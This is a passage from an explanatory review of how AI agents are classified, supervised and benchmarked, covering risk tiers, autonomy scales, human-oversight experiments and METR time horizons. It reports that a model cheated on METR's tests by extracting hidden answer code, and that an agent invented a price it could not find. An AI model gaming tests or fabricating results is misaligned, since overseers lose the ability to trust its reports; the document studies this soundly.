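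*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a system 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Several concern what the system may do, such as how far it acts without supervision, whether it can execute transactions and whether it controls other agents. Others concern the possible harm, including how many people a mistake would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how sensitive the data are. The assessor also assigns the system one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy.

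The scores then place the system in one of three tiers. A score of 3 on any dimension, or a Level 5 rating for autonomy, puts it in Tier 3, the highest. Otherwise, a score of 2 on any dimension puts it in Tier 2. Only a system with the lowest score on all twelve dimensions can be in Tier 1. Tier 1 calls for basic measures such as documentation and audit logs, and Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch. Tier 3 may also require outside validation and the approval of the company's board.

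Liu and colleagues designed this rule so that many low scores could not hide one serious danger. In their examples, a medical or financial advice system averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The framework also calculates an average that is supposed to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but the average can't change the outcome. It reaches the 1.5 threshold only if at least one score is 2 or more, and that score has already moved the system out of Tier 1.

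The lowest tier may therefore be nearly empty. Liu and colleagues score seven typical systems and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and can see internal code. Elsewhere, the framework lists Tier 1 as the expected rating for that kind of tool.

Their example of an agent that makes purchases and payments is more worrying. They give it a 1 for authority to act, a score their guide defines as "read-only or advisory". The guide's score for full authority to execute transactions is 3, which would have moved the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. If the framework's designers can score a payment agent this way, busy staff at other companies will probably disagree about harder cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that their scores are illustrations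 for typical systems, but they report no test of whether different assessors reach the same result.

They also expect critics to say that the rule is too strict and will discourage useful products. They answer that early warnings let developers add safeguards and make products last longer. That is a fair defence of refusing to let low scores cancel a high one, but a weaker defence of a three-point scale on which a payment agent and a tool that suggests code can fall in the same tier.

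### Capability and permission

The other proposal starts from the fact that an employee may be able to do something and still need a manager's approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, applies this idea to AI by giving each system two ratings.

One scale, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. A second scale, the Allowed Autonomy Level, runs from A1 to A5. At A1, a person starts and directs each small task. At A2, the system only gives advice. At A3, it carries out several steps under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4, people set the goal and the limits but don't supervise the steps. At A5, they set only general policies.

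A system's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower permission level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable enough for A4, but the company allows only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depend on it. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company restricts it to advice at A2, because installing the wrong equipment down an oil well is hard to reverse and judging the advice often takes an engineer's experience.

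The separation is useful because a company can give a system more freedom as it gains experience, or less after a problem, without assessing the technology again. The ceiling is less convincing. A thermostat can do almost nothing, yet it runs safely for years without anyone starting each task, which the ceiling would forbid. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table does not allow this.

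The scheme also doesn't address the hardest question, which is whether the risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil answers it with an existing questionnaire, and other companies would have to supply their own. The two examples show that one company can use the method, but Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors prevented or on how often reviewers agreed. They plan to study how ratings vary as more systems go through the process.

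This lack of evidence is common in research on governing AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 and labelled only one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views. Most of the others were conceptual or legal.

### One assistant on three scales

Claude Code shows how far these schemes can diverge. Suppose a programmer tries two modes, Accept edits mode and auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions. The programmer uses each mode first on a separate copy of some internal code, then with access to a live database of customers' medical records. No one has published official ratings for these four cases, but the schemes' definitions imply roughly the following ones.

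| Mode and access | User-role level | ARC tier | Allowed Autonomy Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept edits, separate copy | 2 or 4 | 2 | A3 |
| Auto, separate copy | 4 | 2 | A3 |
| Accept edits, live database | 2 or 4 | 3 | A3 |
| Auto, live database | 4 | 3 | A4 |

The user-role level is uncertain in Accept edits mode because the assistant fits two descriptions. It works out the steps itself and asks the user for approval, which suggests Level 4. But the user can edit the same files and take over at any time, which suggests Level 2. Feng and colleagues put Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, at Level 2. In auto mode the user has much less to do, so Level 4 fits better. The second model's reviews don't count as user involvement, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request. Level 5 would be wrong, since the user can still interrupt and give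 new instructions.

The change of mode doesn't affect the assistant's ARC tier, but the database does. On the separate copy, the assistant's highest scores are 2, for such things as modifying files and seeing internal code. Access to medical records raises its data sensitivity score to 3, which is enough to put it in Tier 3 however often it asks permission. A smaller detail, such as keeping notes between sessions, could also put an assistant in Tier 3 by giving it a 3 for long-term memory.

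The Allowed Autonomy Level rises from A3 to A4 only when an action is irreversible and no person approves it first. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves changes to a shared code repository, which suits A3 because the changes can be reversed. An irreversible action can also qualify for A3 if it has prior human approval. Auto mode on a live database may have neither protection, which would put it at A4 unless reviewers accept the second model as a sufficient safeguard.

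Each result is reasonable for its own purpose. Someone designing the approval screen needs to know the user's role, and a security team needs to know about the medical records. The third scheme is the most useful for deciding whether to let the assistant run, because the danger here comes from the combination of irreversible actions and missing approval. It also leaves the most to the reviewers' judgement.

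### Objections to numbered levels

The oldest complaint about these scales is that they reduce several properties to one number. Rating the properties separately helps, but someone still has to combine the ratings before making a decision. ARC takes the highest score, the efficacy table in effect adds two scores, and ExxonMobil's reviewers weigh everything themselves. These methods can give different answers from the same facts, so anyone who publishes a rating should publish the separate scores too.

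Critics also object that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Software can increase automation and control together. Claude Code, for example, saves copies of files, so the programmer can allow more unsupervised edits and still reverse any of them. None of the ten levels from 1978 describes this combination, although ARC and the Allowed Autonomy Level both take reversibility into account.

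Systems are also difficult to rate because they can change level during a task. SAE rates the feature in use, which works when a car has a few clearly separate features. Feng and colleagues' certificates would instead state a system's maximum level. For Claude Code, that would be the level of its most autonomous mode, which is of little use to an employer that has turned that mode off. A certificate for each permitted configuration would be more informative but would need renewing more often.

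In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue more broadly against fixed categories, because a correct rating can become wrong without anyone changing a setting. A recommendation system's behaviour may drift as its data change, and a group of agents may produce results that no rating of a single agent would predict. Human oversight can also fade. Some credit-scoring programs that began as decision support came to make the decisions in practice, because reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

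Engin and Hand would track three things continuously: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates and who is accountable. Their example is an AI system that helps dispatch ambulances and other emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make the decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city relies more on the system, it does more in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. A label assigned on the first day would not reflect these changes.

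A continuous scale of autonomy can still be divided into categories. Doctors measure height and weight on continuous scales but still use a body mass index of 25 or 30 as a threshold for action. Lenders do the same with credit scores and move the threshold when the economy changes. For AI, one threshold might be the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another might be the point at which a system's recommendations become decisions.

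The best argument for fixed levels is that people need to know in advance which rules apply to them. A developer can't easily design for a category that keeps changing, and a court needs to know which duties applied on the day of an accident. Fixed levels also appeal to lawmakers and armed forces for this reason, and Soder and co-authors have proposed five levels for assigning liability. Engin and Hand accept much of this argument. They compare the problem to fitting a statistical model, where a model that is too rigid misses real changes and one that is too flexible reacts to noise.

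They also concede that nobody has a standard way to measure the three dimensions. They suggest, among other things, that hospitals record how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, since a falling rate could mean that the system now decides in practice. But the rate would also fall if the system made fewer mistakes. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to check whether clinicians still catch the system's errors, for instance by having other doctors review a sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

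## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Researchers can measure how well supervisors catch a machine's errors by planting some and counting how many the supervisors find. They have done this with simulated cockpits and cars and, more recently, with AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why supervisors might do poorly.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, including taking over when the automatic control fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation has removed the daily practice that would prepare the operator for it.

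An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. They may then be unable to tell whether a problem comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing, which some manual operators got by arriving up to half an hour before their shift.

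Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

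Bainbridge's remedies include having operators take manual control for some of every shift, giving them practice on simulators, and designing machines to fail obviously instead of hiding a fault by compensating for it. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and its argument applies unevenly to AI assistants. A programmer can usually take ten minutes over an edit, whereas a reactor operator may have seconds. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. That requires the sustained watching that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

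### Taking back the wheel

In a typical handover experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. The car then signals that the participant must take over, often because of an obstacle ahead. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of this kind. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from under one second to about twenty.

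Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the signal used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. When the average time was longer, times also varied more between drivers, so a warning long enough for the average driver could be much too short for many others.

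Responding is also easier than regaining full control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A driver given ten seconds' warning might therefore have their hands on the wheel long before they are steering well.

### Accepting what the machine says

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges,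 students followed it about 65% of the time.

The students were not trained pilots, but the correct information was on their screens, so lack of information cannot explain their mistakes. They seem to have relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves.

### When people and AI do worse together

These errors would matter less if people and machines usually made up for each other's weaknesses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations or so.

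A doctor can improve with an AI system's help and still do worse than the system would alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, while people using the AI reached 69%. When identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining the two where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore bad advice.

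This complicates the case for human oversight, because companies often automate tasks that the machine does better. But a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the occasional disaster, a benefit that would hardly show up in an average over many ordinary decisions.

Vaccaro and colleagues' result may also depend on what participants had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind that result and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. Joint performance was somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions turned out, although the evidence for this was tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint performance when participants also got this feedback,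 and with worse performance when they didn't.

Another option is to combine judgements made separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and machines made different errors that partly cancelled out. Someone asked to approve a diagnosis already on the screen may not judge the case as independently.

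### Approving an agent's plans and steps

Experiments with AI agents have tested the kind of approval a coding assistant asks for. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 paid participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones. The agent planned and carried out six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card and booking a flight. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

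Three of the six plans had flaws. People who could not edit the plans usually trusted them whether or not they were flawed. They trusted the correct plans 81% to 97% of the time, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 21% of the time.

Editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, and in a task about setting alarms it reduced the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then carried out the plan alone. Editing helped in a currency task, where the plan had put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Reviewing individual steps clearly helped in only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, reviewing steps raised the success rate from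 6% to 23%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of approving an AI assistant's actions, using 113 paid participants from outside the software industry. They supervised the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

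| Arrangement | Approval requests per person | Total time (seconds) | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 142 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 120 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 129 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every one that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved it.

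The rules worked badly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan could not determine why they approved more. Every action involving private data was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People in all three groups still felt they had a lot of control.

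Approving an unrequested action can be reasonable. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. The 59.6% figure therefore probably understates how well people stopped actions they objected to.

An agent that asks for approval after every step wastes time, while one that asks only at the end may have to redo everything after an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut the time needed by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The result applies to errors whose only consequence is the time needed to redo the work, so it doesn't show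 when users should check an irreversible payment.

### Finding mistakes in finished work

When an agent works alone for long stretches, the person's main job is to judge the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but had a hidden fault. The instructions warned participants that passing the test did not mean the code was correct.

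Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. Of the misses with a recorded confidence rating, 79% had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants had gone beyond the required test, for instance by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. But they often chose checks that could not reveal the fault. One program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In about half of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, and in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

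Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks were better targeted in the second. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, which people are less likely to do in ordinary work.

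A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the second figure comes from just six people. These results fit well with Bainbridge's advice that machines should fail in obvious ways.

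Better displays might help people find the less obvious errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only half of the people affected noticed.

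The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the displays may not explain the whole gap. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent had followed a reasonable process, even though it had done one step badly.

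The final study added the list to the agent's full record. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds rather than 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not consider a meaningful improvement. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The list showed a green tick beside each requirement marked as complete, which may have reassured people even when the agent had not met it.

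### When approval is worth its cost

A company can estimate whether to require approval by comparing the losses that a reviewer prevents with the cost of the review. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of one check. Review pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002), a harmful action costs $5,000 and checking an action costs $2. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per action. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions (d = 0.6) reduces that loss by $6 per action, which is more than the check costs. If the reviewer catches only 10% (d = 0.1), the check costs $2 but saves $1. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 20% (d = 0.2).

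In practice, d and c depend on each other. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If careful checking takes five extra minutes and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, c rises from $2 to $7. Review in the example then costs more than it saves, even at d = 0.6.

The catch rate may also fall as the number of requests grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and using automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions. It also suggests slipping known errors into the queue and measuring the share that reviewers catch, which would give a company its own value for d. Companies should probably do this sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators who see too many artificial failures stop trusting the machine.

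Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The second may have needed less review because it gave better signs of which answers to check.

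The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting good actions. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task needed. If each such mistake costs $50, the average cost of a review rises by about $3, and the net benefit at d = 0.6 falls from $4 to about $1.

Catastrophic losses are a more serious omission. If an action has a one in ten million chance of causing $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $5, so a $2 check is still worthwhile at d = 0.6. But a company with only $1 million to lose would count an expected loss of 10 cents and skip the check, leaving other people to bear most of the risk. The company is also unlikely to know p, because it could run the action for years without seeing a failure.

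Some harms, such as a death, cannot be undone. Even if review is worthwhile in these cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions lets 40% through. Where the system can do its job without such an action, a technical limit that makes the action impossible is safer.

### From the laboratory to daily use

People in experiments may be more alert than in daily life. Drivers in a simulator often expect to have to take over at some point, whereas someone on a commute may have gone months without a problem. Errors are also unusually common in the laboratory. A third of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks had a hidden fault, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested. If errors are much rarer at work, people will probably watch less closely there, by Bainbridge's argument. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) gives this some support, since it found in records of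 real use that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it as they gained experience.

On the other hand, participants had little to lose. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. Yan's participants were protecting an imaginary person's money and messages, and people may protect their own more carefully. Professional programmers also know their own code, which should help them choose checks that can reveal a fault.

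Asking users about their experiences has a different problem, because they can report only the failures they noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible did. That might be because experience taught them what to look for, or because people who missed the failure couldn't report it.

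The agents have also changed. People distrusted few of GPT-3.5's flawed plans, but a current model would make different mistakes, and probably fewer. So neither 39% nor 60% is a sound catch rate to use in the formula for a new product. The finding that people can feel sure while missing an error is more likely to apply to new products, because it appeared with two different agents and two kinds of task.

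Even in medicine, where there is much more research, studies seldom follow the effects of supervision for long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task, such as reading a scan, rather than whether patients did better.

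## Tests of models and of the systems built from them

How closely a person needs to watch an AI system depends partly on how often it fails and in what way. Developers and outside evaluators try to find this out by giving systems sets of tasks and counting the successes. They usually publish the score under the model's name, although the model is only part of the system they tested.

### One model, several scores

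Anyone who tests an agent has to choose its scaffold, its tools, a limit on time and computing, and the actions it may take without asking permission. Each choice can change the score. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through a task fails, even if it might have finished with a higher limit, and one that isn't allowed to install missing software may be unable to start.

In *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist then at Princeton University, showed how much the scaffold can matter. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Kapoor ran four of Anthropic's models in two scaffolds: Claude Code and the benchmark's own CORE-Agent.

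| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Claude Code raised the score of Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78%. Opus 4.5 did much better than the older Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, but worse in the other scaffold. The test has only 45 tasks, so the nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 in Claude Code amounts to four tasks and could be chance, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to dismiss as chance. Kapoor then checked the Opus 4.5 answers by hand and raised the 78% to 95%, because the automatic grader had rejected valid answers.

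The effect isn't always this large. In early 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler scaffolds, and neither product did clearly better on METR's software tasks.

A low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something, because a better scaffold may bring the ability out. A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems of how a product will perform if the same model has fewer tools there or must wait for approval. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which is meant to make scores more comparable by running agents through the same testing software on nine benchmarks. It also analyses the agents' logs for shortcuts, which most evaluations seldom detect or penalise.

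Cheating can make a model's test score almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The test result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted attempts to cheat. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects the system around the model.

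### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in human terms. Their 2025 figure for OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes.

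To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish quickly. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.

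Next, METR picks a scaffold by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. It fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half whatever the value of k.

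The time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, although people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, because it writes code faster than people do and looks fewer things up. The two hours is also the time for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might need much less.

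A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. The horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could fairly safely delegate the tasks on which the model always succeeds if it could identify them in advance, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

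### The November 2026 results

METR's older set of tasks became too easy for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and the lengths of many of those were estimated rather than timed.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

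The models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding problems because software can check the answers, but there is no such quick check for whether a research direction is good.

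The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

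Time horizons also don't form an even scale of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

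### Why half the time is not enough

A business that lets an agent work unsupervised usually needs it to succeed much more than half the time. METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate, which are far shorter than those at 50%. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour at 80%, compared with about 12 hours at 50%.

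METR gives no horizon at a 99% success rate. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the two GPT-5 figures are enough to determine the curve, with k at about 0.8, and to calculate what the formula implies at higher success rates.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
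| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | Extrapolated from the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extrapolated from the curve |

The figures in the last two rows are rough, but their direction is clear enough. They assume that the curve keeps its shape where there are few data, and Fithian's results give reason to doubt that for short tasks. An agent that does five tasks a day will fail about once a day at 80% reliability and about once every 20 days at 99%.

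Even a 99% horizon wouldn't show how an agent fails. METR gives the same score to an agent that stops and reports a problem as to one that announces success after deleting the wrong files. A supervisor can easily deal with the first, but the second needs the kind of checking that people did badly in the experiments on hidden faults. Decisions about supervision depend on how likely a harmful action is and how large the loss would be, and success rates on self-contained tasks don't measure either.

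Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly have answers that software can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when graders judged the whole result rather than only whether it passed automatic tests.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A manager deciding what to delegate would need these separate figures, because a single average for "research tasks" would hide the difference.

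Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data show that benchmarks are badly misleading. He estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index, and it is almost as long as the horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models at a success rate of only 50%. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible to complete as written. But a large gap would remain even if Naam's estimate were several times too high. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models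 on tasks from its own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that topped its index of capabilities.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Reliability also falls short on shorter tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

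Kelly and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, and given four tries, they solved every family of question variants. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. A typical leading model failed somewhere in about 19 of the 136 families. Another model could solve nearly every family given several tries but was consistent on only 18.6%.

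Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text or symbols, so developers can't make the models reliable with more computing alone.

These figures show how a capability score can hide inconsistency. If a company tries a system once on each kind of job, sees it succeed and then removes the reviewer, it has measured only the single-try rate. The figures don't estimate how often a model errs in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

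Kelly and colleagues left out tools and scaffolds so that the results would reflect the model alone. A scaffold could make a product more reliable than its model, for instance by running a calculation in code or comparing several answers. It could also make the product less reliable, since an agent that misreads a picture early in a task may base many later steps on the mistake.

### Measuring autonomy apart from capability

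None of these tests measures autonomy. A time horizon is measured on agents that work without help, so it doesn't show whether a product consults its user at every step or never does.

Feng and colleagues proposed an assisted evaluation that measures the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. This method can give a careless agent a low autonomy level. Its data could still be valuable if testers published the agent's success rate for each kind of user involvement instead of a single level.

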